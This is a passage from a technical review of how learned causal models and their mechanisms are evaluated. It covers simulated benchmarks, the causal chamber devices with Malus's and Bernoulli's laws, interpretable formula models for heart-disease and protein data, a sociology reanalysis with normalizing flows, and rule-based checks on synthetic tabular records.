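| Causal normalizing flow | 0.463 | 0.016 |

The diffusion model was the best of the four on linear mechanisms and the worst on random networks. Even on linear mechanisms, it had a few very large errors that the average obscures, the largest being 34. VACA had much larger errors than the causal normalizing flow in the simulations by Javaloy and colleagues, but here it did best on the random networks. However, it crashed in 53% of the linear tests and 5% of the others.

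All four models had smaller errors on the random networks. Panayiotou and colleagues suggest that small random networks tend to be smooth functions, which are easy for other networks to learn. A benchmark made of random networks may therefore make neural methods look better than they would on a mechanism like Malus's law.

### Choosing the test systems

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that causal machine learning needs simulations, because no real dataset records what would have happened to the same case under another treatment. But they criticize how researchers design them. Researchers who want their own method to win may choose systems that suit it, often without noticing. A simulation also contains only the effects that someone thought to include.

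Small choices in how a benchmark is built can change how methods rank on it. Alicia Curth and colleagues showed this in 2021 with IHDP, a popular benchmark that combines records from an infant health programme with simulated outcomes. When they changed the formula for the outcomes but kept the children's recorded traits the same, the methods ranked differently.

Training the simulator on real data does not remove the problem. RealCause, a widely used program, fits a generative model to a dataset and produces new cases with a supposedly known treatment effect. Poinsot and colleagues repeated its published test on IHDP, where the true average effect is 4.02, and confirmed the reported error of 0.17. But with 20 different random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77, and across 100 versions of the dataset, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The ranking of the tested methods also changed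 with the seed.

Their remedy is to state five things about any simulated experiment: the set of causal models, the causal questions, the training data, the algorithm that generates all of these, and the distribution of test cases that the algorithm produces. The last is easy to overlook. For example, there are 256 functions from four categories to four categories, and only 24 are one-to-one. If a generator picked evenly among all 256, more than 90% of the test mechanisms would merge some categories. This would make the benchmark hard for methods that need invertible mechanisms, even if nobody intended it.

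Poinsot and colleagues also want researchers to test methods on systems that violate the methods' assumptions. They did this with causal normalizing flows, which assume smooth, invertible mechanisms. In one system, they broke this assumption by passing the noise through a sine wave or a piecewise linear function. The counterfactual errors barely rose, perhaps because the noise and the parent variables hardly interacted in that system. Poinsot and colleagues then took two models from Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman that produce identical data but imply different counterfactuals, and trained the flow on that data. The flow always learned the same model, so its errors were large whenever the other was true.

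### Learning formulas instead of networks

*EML-CD*, by Sota Asanuma of SoftBank, is unusual in scoring the learned functions themselves. It replaces the network with a trainable formula built from a single operation:

eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y)

Nested copies of this operation, together with the number 1, can express every elementary function. The exponential needs one copy, since exp(x) = eml(x, 1). The logarithm needs three:

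ln x = eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1))

The innermost copy gives e − ln x, and the next gives exp(e − ln x). The outermost subtracts the logarithm of this result from e, which leaves ln x.

Each arrow in the causal graph gets its own tree of these operations, with terms of the form ax + b at the ends of the branches. A tree of depth three has 24 adjustable numbers. Every junction has a gate. When the gate is off, the junction passes on its left-hand input unchanged, so a tree with every gate off is a straight line. The gates start half open, and training gradually pushes each one fully on or off. Rounding them only after training doesn't work. When Asanuma tried it on one arrow, R², the share of the variance that the formula explains, fell from 0.67 to −0.94, which is worse than always predicting the average.

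The method also has to find the graph. It fits a tree to every ordered pair of variables, ranks the pairs by R², and adds arrows in that order, skipping any that would create a loop. Asanuma concedes that this is a rule of thumb, because a good fit does not show which variable is the cause. The method models a variable with several parents as the sum of its trees plus noise.

The easiest test used one function at a time, with one cause, one effect, little noise and 2,000 cases. The cause was spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5. For ten of the 11 families of function, the curves learned by the trees had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the true curves on new data. These were linear, quadratic, cubic, cosine, tanh, exponential, square root, sigmoid, logarithm and absolute value. The correlation was 0.84 for the other, a faster wave, sin(1.5x).

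A correlation of 0.96 is strong evidence for some of these functions and weak evidence for others. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, but over this range a straight line has a correlation of about 0.97 with it, so a tree could reach 0.96 without capturing the levelling off. The cosine is symmetric around zero, so a straight line has no correlation with it, and a correlation of 0.96 is much stronger evidence that the tree has captured the shape of the curve.

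Asanuma next simulated three systems of ten variables. Each variable had 1.5 parents on average, and the mechanisms came from five families: linear, sine, quadratic, cosine and tanh. The mean squared difference between learned and true functions was 3.67, compared with 7,644 for a rival method that chooses from a fixed dictionary of five functions.

Nearly all of the second figure comes from one of the three systems, where the function chosen from the dictionary extrapolated badly and gave an error of about 23,000. The trees avoided this error, but we can't conclude that they were typically two thousand times as accurate. They learned nearly linear mechanisms well, but they only partly captured the levelling off of tanh and did not reliably find the cosine, even though both functions had passed the one-function test.

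Asanuma attributes the poor result to shallower trees (depth two instead of three), more noise and the need to find the graph at the same time. All three changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. The graphs were also inaccurate, with an average of 14.0 arrows missing, extra or reversed, compared with 14.3 for the dictionary. These systems have about 15 arrows, so a method that drew none would make about 15 errors.

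**Protein signalling.** Asanuma also applied the method to measurements of 11 signalling proteins in 853 cells. There are no true functions to compare with here, but biologists have an agreed graph with 17 arrows. The method found about six of them, and about three quarters of the arrows it drew were correct. Its equation for the effect of the protein Raf on Mek, in standardized units, is

Mek = 1.41·eml(a, eml(b, c))

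where a = 0.35·Raf − 0.50, b = 0.45 − 0.21·Raf and c = 0.27 − 0.05·Raf.

The printed equation isn't quite the fitted function. To keep the arithmetic stable, the program raises any number below 0.5 to 0.5 before taking its logarithm. Here c is below 0.5 whenever Raf is above −4.6, which should cover practically every cell. What the program actually computes is therefore

Mek = 1.41·[exp(a) − ln(exp(b) + 0.69)]

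At the average level of Raf, this function has a slope of about 0.50, whereas the equation as printed gives 0.37.

For the effect of Erk on Akt, all the gates that matter switched off, leaving a straight line, Akt = 1.222·Erk, with an R² of 0.62. This slope is suspicious because when both variables are standardized, the least-squares slope equals their correlation and can't exceed 1, so some other line would fit better. The equation for PKC and P38 has an R² of 0.63. Its slope changes sign and jumps where the program's numerical limits take effect.

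The constants also change with the random seed, so a biologist could use such an equation to learn the direction of the Raf effect but should not treat its constants as measurements.

### Two laboratory devices with known laws

The causal chambers are real devices for testing methods against effects that nobody thought to simulate. Gamella and colleagues described them in 2024 and published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

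The wind tunnel has a fan at each end, barometers inside and outside, and a hatch that opens an extra hole. It records 32 variables, and the user can set 21 of them. The light tunnel has a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs, two rotating polarizers, a camera, and light sensors in front of, between and behind the polarizers. It records 41 variables besides the images, and the user can set 32 of them. A chamber can take millions of measurements in a day without supervision.

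Gamella and colleagues drew a causal graph for each chamber from its design, then checked every arrow with a randomized experiment. The onboard computer repeatedly chose between two settings at random, waited and took a measurement. A statistical test compared the measurements under the two settings. Every effect was unmistakable except the exhaust fan's effect on the barometer at the intake, which was only a few pascals. The experiment took place on a windy day in Zurich, when the outside pressure fluctuated by about 100 pascals. Outside pressure is also a hidden common cause in this controlled device, because it affects every barometer at once.

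Two of the relationships serve as test equations. For the light sensor behind the polarizers, Malus's law takes the form

I = β₁·cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ stands for the light that leaks through when the polarizers are at right angles. With β₀ and β₁ fitted to the measurements, the law explained 99% of the variance with the lamp at full brightness and 93% at a quarter of that setting, where noise matters more. The leak depends strongly on colour. By the manufacturers' figures, the pair of polarizers passes 29% of red light when aligned and 2% when crossed, but 33% and 18% of blue light. One formula for white light is therefore already a simplification.

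The other test equation is Bernoulli's principle. One barometer in the wind tunnel faces the airflow and another faces away from it, and their readings differ by

P_up − P_down = ½ρv² + Δ

where ρ is the density of the air, v is its speed and Δ is a constant offset of about 7.1 pascals between the two instruments. Since the speed of the air is proportional to the speed ω of the intake fan, the right-hand side becomes cω² + Δ for some constant c. The formula is simpler than Malus's law, but the fan's specifications imply that the first term reaches only about 13 pascals at full speed, so the signal is weak compared with the noise.

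### The same law in real and simulated data

Gamella and colleagues gave 1,000 real measurements of each law to a symbolic regression program, a network trained beforehand to read a table of data and write a formula for it. They ran it five times on each law with different random starts.

In five runs on the real light-tunnel data, the program returned five different formulas, which all fitted the data about equally well. The researchers then simulated data by fitting Malus's law to the measurements and adding Gaussian noise. On these data, the program found the correct law in all five runs.

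For Bernoulli's principle, the formulas varied from run to run on both the real and the simulated data. A weak signal may be enough to explain that failure, and a simulation would have predicted it. For Malus's law, by contrast, the simulation predicted success, but the method failed on the real device.

Gamella and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but the two datasets differ in ways that may matter. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* reports that the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the sensors in a complicated way. The polarizer angles also change the relative strength of the noise, whereas the simulation simply added noise to the signal. In addition, the motors can leave a polarizer at a slightly different angle from the one requested. Simulating these effects one at a time would show which of them impairs the program's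 performance.

The case study covers one program, with its default settings and five runs per dataset. It shows that the program can succeed on simulated data and fail on real data that follow the same law, but not how often this happens. The formulas from the real data may still have predicted brightness well at the angles tested, but they varied too much for any one of them to be called the law.

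The sanity check found a similar gap in a different task, where a method had to infer the lamp's colour settings and the polarizer angles from images without being given the true values. The values that one method recovered had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true ones on simulated images, but only 0.29 on real images from the tunnel. The two sets of images look much alike, but the simulator added no noise. An ordinary network trained with the true values could recover them from the real images, so those images did contain the necessary information.

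Most of the other methods failed on the simulated images too. The researchers regard only a failure as truly informative, because a method that can't handle such a simple device will probably struggle with anything more complex, while one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. They also programmed the causal relationships among the colours and angles, so the test concerns only the real function from those settings to the images.

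### Formula trees in the light tunnel

*EML-CD* includes a test on six variables from the Malus experiment. The model adds up functions of one variable each, which does not suit this law. A standard identity makes the problem visible:

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) = ½ + ½·cos(2θ₁)·cos(2θ₂) + ½·sin(2θ₁)·sin(2θ₂)

The angles appear only in products. If the second polarizer is equally likely to be at any angle, those products average to zero, and turning the first polarizer doesn't change the average brightness. A program that examines one variable at a time would conclude that neither polarizer affects the brightness.

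| Method | Correct share of the arrows drawn | Share of true arrows found | Arrows wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.19 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Formula trees, depth 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Formula trees, depth 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Trees that can combine two variables | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6 |
| The same, using records of the interventions | 1.00 | 0.33 | 4 |

These scores are consistent with a true graph of six arrows, with the depth-2 trees finding two of them and adding one false arrow. Deeper trees found none of the six. Allowing a tree to combine two variables, as in θ₁ − θ₂, raised the number of correct arrows to three but also added three false ones. The last version considered as possible causes only the variables that the experimenters had set directly, which removed all the false arrows and one correct one.

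Asanuma reports only graph scores for the tunnel, which is a missed opportunity because the tunnel is the only real system in the study with a known formula. A simple, direct test would be to fit a mechanism for the light reading with both angles as inputs, then subtract β₁·cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀ from its predictions at angles held out of training.

### A change of sensor setting

In another case study, Gamella and colleagues gave the intake fan a short burst of power and recorded the pressure at 50 moments. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 4,000 such curves to predict the position of the hatch. During training, the barometer averaged four readings for each measurement. Changing this to eight was enough to make the network's predictions fail.

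The number of readings averaged is a direct cause of the measured pressure, even though averaging more readings only makes the barometer more precise and the two sets of curves look almost the same. This number never varied during training, so the network could not learn from the data to ignore its effects. The researchers repeated the training from 16 random starts, so the result is not explained by one unlucky network.

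However, the network is not a mechanism in the tunnel's SCM, because it predicts a cause (the hatch position) from its effect (the pressure). Its failure does not show that a network predicting the pressure from the hatch, the fans and the sensor settings would also fail.

In a simpler light tunnel experiment, Gamella and colleagues used 100 measurements to fit linear models that predict the reading of the first light sensor. One model used only the red, green and blue settings of the lamp, which are direct causes of the reading. Others used readings from other sensors, either alongside the lamp settings or instead of them. These models predicted better under the training conditions but worse when an intervention affected the sensors they relied on. The model with only direct causes was the most stable across all conditions. One would hope for this stability from a true mechanism, but the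 true relationship here is close to linear, which made it easy for a linear model to learn.

### First-principles models of increasing fidelity

The approximate models that Gamella and colleagues provide for the chambers' harder processes come in series, each model closer to the device than the last. The simplest model of the pressure in the wind tunnel is

P = P_outside + S·(ω_in/ω_max)² − S·(ω_out/ω_max)²

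where ω_in and ω_out are the speeds of the intake and exhaust fans, ω_max is their maximum speed, and S is 74.8 pascals, the highest pressure that one fan can produce. A fan reaches that pressure only when it blows into a closed box. The second model therefore accounts for the trade-off between the pressure a fan produces and the air it moves. The third lets the hatch change that trade-off.

With the intake fan at full speed and the exhaust fan off, the models' suggested constants give the following rise in pressure:

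| Model | Hatch closed | Hatch open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maximum pressure | 74.8 Pa | 74.8 Pa |
| 2. With airflow | 22.4 Pa | 22.4 Pa |
| 3. With airflow and hatch | 22.4 Pa | 11.2 Pa |

All three equations come from accepted physics, but the first predicts more than three times the pressure of the second. A modeller who compared a network only with the first would wrongly attribute the equation's error to the network. Even the third equation treats the fans as independent, although in the tunnel each fan affects how easily the other turns.

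The models of the camera image follow the same pattern. The first applies Malus's law to the lamp's colours as if the polarizers and the camera were perfect. The second adds the camera's sensitivity to each colour, its white balance and overexposure. The third adds the different amounts of red, green and blue light that leak through the polarizers.

Because each simplification is known, the models can also serve as deliberately imperfect expert equations. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses them as simulators that leave out part of the physics. The tasks are to infer the hatch position from real pressure curves, and the lamp's colour and the factor cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) from real images.

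### Learned causal models tested on the chambers

Researchers have since tested several learned causal models on the chambers, mostly by scoring the graphs the models learned. *Flow based approach for Dynamic Temporal Causal models* (2025) fits normalizing flows to wind-tunnel data in which the operating conditions change over time. The method identified the conditions with 99.9% accuracy, but its graph had an F1 score of only 38.5%. F1 combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. Neither number measures whether the flows learned the right functions.

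Graph scores can also rank the same graphs in opposite orders. In *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for finding causal graphs, an established method called GIES found 72% of the light tunnel's arrows and had an F1 of 0.53, but it drew so many false arrows that its graph had 71 errors. An empty graph would have had an F1 of zero but only 57 errors, one for each arrow in the true graph.

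Testing predicted effects comes closer to testing what a mechanism is used for. *CIDER-FM* (Gao, Reuter and colleagues, 2026) trained a single network in advance on many simulated SCMs. The network takes a new dataset as input and predicts the result of an intervention without further training. The dataset can include experiments on variables other than the one being intervened on. In the light tunnel, the network had to use ordinary measurements and experiments on the lamp's green setting to predict how the red setting affects the sensor behind the polarizers.

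| Method | R² on real measurements |
|---|---|
| CIDER-FM, with experiments on green | 0.367 |
| A version trained for observations only | 0.360 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.338 |
| TabPFN, a general prediction model | 0.156 |

The standard errors of the first three scores are nearly 0.03, too large to distinguish the scores. In simulations with linear mechanisms, adding experiments cut the mean squared error from 472 to 95. In the tunnel, the error fell only from 6,861 to 6,810. The gain was also small in simulations with more complex mechanisms, where the error fell from 299 to 289, so the tunnel alone doesn't explain the small improvement.

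An R² of 0.37 is also hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues withheld the polarizer angles. The same lamp setting can give a bright or a dim reading depending on the angles, so even the true effect of colour would leave much of the variation unexplained. Comparing the prediction with Malus's law averaged over the angles would separate errors in the learned effect from variation that no model could predict without the angles.

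*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) compares an effect directly. It examines pretrained forecasting models, which predict a series of measurements and can take other series, such as a fan's power, as inputs. In the chamber data, the fans and lamps follow random walks set by the computer, so a regression on all the data gives the true effect of each. Within a short stretch, however, two random walks often rise and fall together by chance, which makes their effects hard to separate.

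When the intake fan's power changed, the models' forecasts of the pressure moved by only 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect. For the red light and a colour sensor, the figure was 0.6 to 0.8. The response was just as weak in stretches where the two inputs hardly overlapped, so the paper concludes that the models were largely insensitive to the input rather than allowing for the overlap. Its simulated tests had not revealed this failure. A repaired version did respond to interventions, but the size of its response relative to the true effect still depended on the system.

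## Field data where experts can judge the learned function

For hospital records and social surveys, no known law like Malus's law gives the true mechanism, and an experiment to find it would often be unethical or take decades. A modeller can still show the learned function to an expert, compare it with a formula the field uses, or count how often generated records break a rule that real ones should obey. These checks are weaker than comparison with a known law because the expert, the formula or the rule may be wrong.

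### Causal models built from curves

An expert can only judge a function they can read. Almodóvar and colleagues designed their model, KaCGM, for this purpose. It is an additive noise model in which each mechanism is a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN). In the simplest version, which has no hidden layers, the learned function is a sum of one curve per parent:

f(pa) = φ₁(pa₁) + φ₂(pa₂) + …

Each curve φ combines a fixed shape with a spline (a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces), and training adjusts both. Hidden layers let the network combine its inputs in more complicated ways but make the result harder to read. An interactive page for the *KaCGM* model shows full formulas only for the version without hidden layers.

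The modeller must supply the causal graph and assume that it has no hidden common causes. For a continuous variable, training uses least squares with a penalty on complexity. For a binary variable, the network's output passes through the logistic function to give a probability, so the model does not represent the noise explicitly. The model can still predict the effects of interventions, but it predicts a single counterfactual outcome only if every variable downstream of the intervention is continuous.

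Almodóvar and colleagues check a fitted model with the tests of noise independence and distribution match described earlier, and also compare it with a more flexible model, such as a causal normalizing flow. If the flow fits clearly better, the noise is probably not additive. They tried this on a simulated system where they could adjust how far the noise departed from additivity. As the departure grew, the KAN's fit worsened and its noise became dependent on the parents, while the flow still did well on both.

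A model that passes goes through three simplifications:

1. Among the networks that fit about equally well, choose the one with the fewest hidden layers.
2. Remove the curves that contribute little.
3. Replace each remaining curve with elementary functions, such as polynomials, exponentials or sines.

The modeller refits the noise distribution after each step and repeats the tests, rejecting any simplification that worsens the results by more than a chosen threshold.

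### Results where the answer is known

Almodóvar and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated systems before applying it to patient data. Each system had three to five variables and 1,000 training cases. They also used a partly simulated version of the protein-signalling data, which keeps the real measurements of proteins with no parents in the graph and generates the others from random equations, with or without additive noise.

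The table gives the average absolute error in the counterfactuals, with variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns give the accuracy of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, in telling generated protein data from the reference data. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Model | Error, 11 systems | Error, proteins, additive | Error, proteins, non-additive | Classifier, additive | Classifier, non-additive |
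|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | 0.051 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 54% | 67% |
| KAN without hidden layers | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 54% | 68% |
| Additive noise model with standard regressions | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 53% | 61% |
| Diffusion-based causal model | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 56% | 59% |
| Causal normalizing flow | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 53% | 55% |

The third model fits several classical regression methods to each variable and keeps the one that predicts best. On the 11 systems, its counterfactual errors were about half those of the KANs. Six of these systems are entirely linear, which may help explain the gap, since a linear fit has exactly the right form for them. The third model also trained much faster, taking about 0.3 seconds on the additive protein data, while the KAN took more than six minutes.

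An error of 0.05 is still small, and it is more informative about the learned function than most benchmark scores are. When the true noise is additive, any error in a variable directly below the intervention must come from the learned difference f(pa′) − f(pa). However, the scores cover only generated data and counterfactuals. Almodóvar and colleagues had the true formulas for all 11 systems, so they could also have checked whether the third simplification recovers a formula such as 2·tanh(2x), which appears in one of the systems.

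The protein results show that a failed distribution test does not measure how wrong a model's causal answers are. When the noise stopped being additive, the classifier's accuracy against the KAN rose from 54% to 67%, correctly indicating that the assumption of additive noise was wrong, but the KAN's counterfactual error hardly changed. The two settings use different random equations, so this doesn't prove that non-additive noise is harmless.

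The KANs did better when the researchers turned one variable in each of the 11 systems into three categories. With a network designed for categories, a classifier could tell the model's predictions under interventions from the true results only 52% of the time, compared with 56% for the standard regressions and 62% for the flow. This comparison is more relevant to what follows because medical records usually mix measurements with categories.

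### An equation for heart disease

Almodóvar and colleagues then applied KaCGM to a cardiovascular dataset for estimating the probability of a major cardiac event. They took the causal graph from earlier work and assumed it was correct, but replaced two of its variables with the continuous measurements behind them. They replaced obesity with body mass index (BMI), which is weight relative to height, and hypertension with systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading.

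One variable in the graph is ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. If p is the probability of ischemia, the simplified mechanism is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.055·age² + 0.173·age + 0.031·BMI² + 0.114·BMI + 0.046·systolic² + 0.155·systolic + 0.743·diabetes − 1.871

Age, BMI and systolic pressure are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for others. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds.

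Much of this would look reasonable to a doctor. A patient without diabetes who is average in age, weight and blood pressure has a predicted risk of 13.3%. Diabetes roughly doubles the odds, since e^0.743 ≈ 2.1, and raises the predicted risk to 24.5%. Near these averages, risk increases with each of the other three variables.

The squared terms cause trouble at low values. The slope of the age contribution is 0.110·age + 0.173, which is zero at

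age = −0.173/0.110 ≈ −1.57

Below that point, about 1.6 standard deviations under the average age, the predicted risk rises again as patients get younger. BMI and systolic pressure behave in the same way:

| Input | Risk is lowest at | Share of patients below that point, if the input is normally distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −1.57 | 6% |
| BMI | −1.84 | 3% |
| Systolic pressure | −1.68 | 5% |

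For a patient without diabetes and with average BMI and blood pressure, the risk falls as age decreases, reaching 11.8% at the turning point, and then rises to 13.1% at three standard deviations below the average age. If the patients' average age were 60, with a standard deviation of 12, the formula would give a 24-year-old almost the same risk of ischemia as a 60-year-old, and a cardiologist should object to that.

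An upturn at low weight or low blood pressure is less strange, because a very low value can be a sign of serious illness. But the illness would then cause both the low reading and the ischemia, so the upturn could be real in the records and still wrongly predict what happens when a doctor lowers someone's blood pressure.

The upturn for age may come from the choice of elementary functions rather than from the patients. Any parabola has to turn somewhere. An exponential curve with the same height, slope and curvature at the average age never does:

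0.272·(e^(0.636·age) − 1)

At an age two standard deviations below the average, the parabola gives a risk of 12.0% and the exponential 11.2%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would take more than 15,000 patients of that age. The data are unlikely to show which curve is better, so the doctor's knowledge that ischemia is rarer in the young is a good reason to prefer the exponential.

The formula also has no products of inputs, so it implies that diabetes multiplies the odds by 2.1 at every age and blood pressure. A doctor who believes diabetes matters more for younger patients would have to ask for a model that allows this, then see whether it fits better.

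The learned function implies that lowering systolic pressure from one standard deviation above the average to the average cuts the odds of ischemia by 18%, while lowering it from one standard deviation below the average to two below cuts them by only 2%. Randomized trials of blood pressure drugs could test the first prediction, although the comparison would need the standard deviation in units of pressure, such as mmHg.

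The cardiac data were much harder to imitate than the simulated data. The paper's plot of the random forest's accuracy has an axis running from 76% to 84%, so the classifier could usually tell generated patients from real ones. An accuracy of 76% on new cases implies that at least 52% of the generated records would have to change before the two sets matched. On the non-additive protein data, where the KAN's assumptions were known to be wrong, the accuracy in detecting its generated records was only 67%.

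The same plot includes the causal normalizing flow and the diffusion model, so they apparently did no better than this range. The comparison with a flexible model may therefore fail to reject the KAN because every candidate fits badly. Part of the mismatch could be harmless. For example, if the hospital rounded its blood pressure readings, a classifier might identify generated values by their decimals. The classifier also examines whole records, so the mismatch may come from a mechanism other than the one for ischemia.

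The independence test can't be applied to ischemia because the variable is binary and the model never recovers its noise. The ischemia equation, which a doctor would most want to check, has therefore passed fewer tests than the equations for continuous variables such as blood pressure.

### How much an expert's approval counts

Almodóvar and colleagues report neither a review of the formula by clinicians nor the number of patients in the dataset. Readers can still find the formula's turning points by hand, which is an advantage over a network with thousands of weights. A clinician's review would add knowledge that isn't in the dataset, but it would add less if clinicians often approved wrong formulas.

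Suppose, for illustration, that a cardiologist would accept 90% of correct age curves and 60% of wrong ones, because most wrong curves still rise with age over most of their range. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a curve is correct by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Rejection divides those odds by four, because the cardiologist would reject 10% of correct curves and 40% of wrong ones. An objection is usually stronger evidence than approval if the reviewer is inclined to accept anything plausible.

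A doctor's agreement with the signs of the effects is particularly weak support for the learned function. In the ischemia formula, risk rises with age, BMI, blood pressure and diabetes around the average patient. An ordinary regression on the same records would very likely show the same signs, and so might a model with a hidden common cause. The doctor's opinion is more useful at the extremes, where there are few patients to constrain the curve and the doctor knows something about such patients from other sources.

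An expert who sees a finished curve can often think of a reason for its shape, as with the upturn at low blood pressure. It would be stricter for the modeller to ask for the expected direction, turning points and rough size of each effect before showing the result. The modeller could also mix the learned curve with altered versions, such as the parabola and the exponential for age, and ask the expert to choose without knowing which one came from the network.

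Expert review often covers only the causal graph. *TabStruct* (2025), a benchmark for programs that generate tables of data, describes its test systems as having expert-validated causal structures. An expert who confirms that age affects ischemia has approved an arrow in the graph but not the shape of the function, since the parabola and the exponential are both consistent with that arrow.

### Old equations in sociology

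Sociologists have a long record of published causal equations, which makes it possible to compare a network with what the field believed before. In 1967, Peter Blau and Otis Dudley Duncan used Sewall Wright's path analysis to study how American men got their jobs. They had a 1962 survey of about 20,000 men aged 20 to 64. Their model has five variables: the father's education, the father's occupational status, the son's education, the status of the son's first job, and the status of his job in 1962. Each of the son's variables is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. For his job in 1962, the equation has the form

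Y = a + b·X + c·U + d·W + noise

where X is the father's status, U is the son's education and W is the status of his first job.

No theory of society requires these relationships to be linear. In *Deep Learning With DAGs*, Balgi, Daoud and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually assume a functional form for convenience. They kept Blau and Duncan's causal graph but replaced the equations with a causal-graphical normalizing flow, a method from the earlier paper *Personalized Public Policy Analysis in Social Sciences using Causal-Graphical Normalizing Flows* (2022). The reanalysis appeared in *Sociological Methods & Research* in 2025.

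The flow converts each variable v into standard normal noise:

z = α(pa) + ∫₀^v β(t, pa) dt

Two networks compute α and β from the parents. The second network's output is always positive, so z must increase with v. The theorem on monotone mechanisms requires this direction to be fixed. The researchers used the trained flow to simulate the sons' average job status with the father's status set to a range of values. The resulting curve can be compared with the straight line.

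The flow reproduced the main 1967 result, a strong positive relationship between the status of fathers and sons. However, the effect of the father's status departed from a straight line at the top and bottom of the scale. The son's education made a modest difference up to high school and a much larger one beyond it. A single slope for education would average over these two ranges, overstating the benefit of an extra year for someone who left school early and understating it for someone deciding whether to go to college.

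Here the mismatch is probably evidence against the old equation, because the straight line was a convention, the sample is large, and a steeper return to higher education is plausible. But a sociologist would want to know how much of the bend comes from the scale. The index of occupational status, which runs from 0 to 96, combines the average income and average education of people in each occupation, so jobs that mostly employ graduates score highly partly for that reason. Repeating the analysis with earnings as the outcome would help to separate this effect from a real rise in the return to education.

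Another finding needs more caution. Balgi and colleagues split the effect of the father's status into a part that passes through the son's education and a part that does not. The part that passes through education was small for low-status fathers and large for high-status ones, and they take this as a departure from the linear model. However, they calculated it for steps of unequal length, between the points 9, 14, 18, 41 and 61 on the father's scale. The step from 14 to 18 is four points and the next is 23, so a straight line would also give an effect almost six times as large for the longer step. Dividing each effect by the length of its step would show how much of the pattern comes from curvature.

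**Hidden causes.** The old equation and the flow use the same survey and the same graph, so their agreement is not independent evidence of causation. If ambition leads some men both to stay in school and to find better jobs, both models will include part of ambition's effect in their estimates of education's effect. The researchers tested how much such hidden causes could change the result by retraining the flow under a range of assumed correlations between the noise terms for education and job status. The education curve was fairly stable for the correlations they considered plausible. It began to flatten only when the correlation was large, and even then the estimated effect of education after high school was strong. Experts must also judge whether the plausible range is wide enough.

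Balgi and colleagues also revisited a 2019 study by Xiang Zhou on whether college weakens the link between parents' income and their children's. The sample was smaller, with 4,673 people from a survey that began in 1979. Zhou's method was also flexible, so this comparison tests whether two flexible methods agree, not whether a conventional equation was right.

The flow estimated how much a person's income rank would rise if their parents' income moved from the first to the third quartile. The rise would be 0.097 (90% confidence interval 0.062 to 0.131) if nobody finished college and 0.077 (−0.026 to 0.103) if everyone did. Balgi and colleagues read these estimates as fairly similar, in line with Zhou's conclusion that expanding college would do little for income mobility. But the second interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with college removing the influence of parental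 income altogether, which is close to the view that Zhou's study disputes.

Zhou's sample is also small for this method. In simulations with datasets of 2,000 to 128,000 cases, the flow's estimates for a simple linear system had little bias even in small samples. For a system with curved relationships, varying effects and irregular noise, bias was noticeable below about 8,000 cases and became small for most effects between 16,000 and 32,000. The 1962 survey is large enough for bias to be small for most effects, but Zhou's sample is large enough only if the true relationships are simple. A smooth curve from a flow trained on a few thousand people could therefore differ from an old equation because of error in the flow.

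Fitting the linear equation takes far less data and computing than training the flow. For the 1962 survey, training the flow and producing estimates took about three hours on a powerful graphics processor. The confidence intervals required retraining it 600 times, which took another 44 hours on a computing cluster.

### Rules that every record should obey

Experts are expensive, but a computer can apply some of their knowledge automatically. For instance, a husband in a census record should be male, and nobody should have more years of work experience than their age allows. Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) used rules like these in *TabSCM* to test a causal model that generates artificial records.

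TabSCM uses an algorithm to find a causal graph in the data. It then models each variable that has parents, with a small diffusion model if the variable is continuous and a set of decision trees if it is categorical. Variables without parents keep roughly their observed distributions.

The table shows the percentage of records that break each of four rules, in the real data and in the output of TabSCM and three other generators. GReaT is a language model trained to write table rows, TabSyn is a diffusion model that generates whole records, and CTGAN is an adversarially trained generator.

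| Rule | Real data | TabSCM | GReaT | TabSyn | CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Californian housing district lies in California | 2.24 | 6.95 | 3.96 | 6.75 | 20.9 |
| Level of education matches its numerical code | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.92 | 0.78 | 55.1 |
| A husband is male and a wife is female | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 10.83 |
| Work experience is possible at the person's age | 7.60 | 7.36 | 7.82 | 7.43 | 4.79 |

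TabSCM did well on three of the rules. On the first, it put about 7% of its districts outside California, three times the rate in the real data. Some real districts also fall outside because the researchers took the state's boundary from a separate source, which doesn't quite match the recorded coordinates.

The lowest violation rate in a row is not always the best result. Jacob and colleagues mark CTGAN as the winner on work experience, with 4.79% of its records breaking the rule. But 7.60% of the real records break it, so CTGAN did not reproduce the real rate, while TabSCM came within a quarter of a percentage point of it. Whether a generator should reproduce these violations depends on their cause. If clerks entered some ages wrongly, a user may want a generator that omits those errors. If the assumed minimum working age is too high, the real records are correct and the rule needs to change.

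Averages can also hide an occasional breakdown. GReaT's average violation rate on the education rule is 9.92%, with a standard deviation of 22.2 percentage points over five runs. Those figures would result if four runs never broke the rule and the fifth broke it about half the time. In that case, someone who generated a single dataset would see a violation rate of either zero or about 50%.

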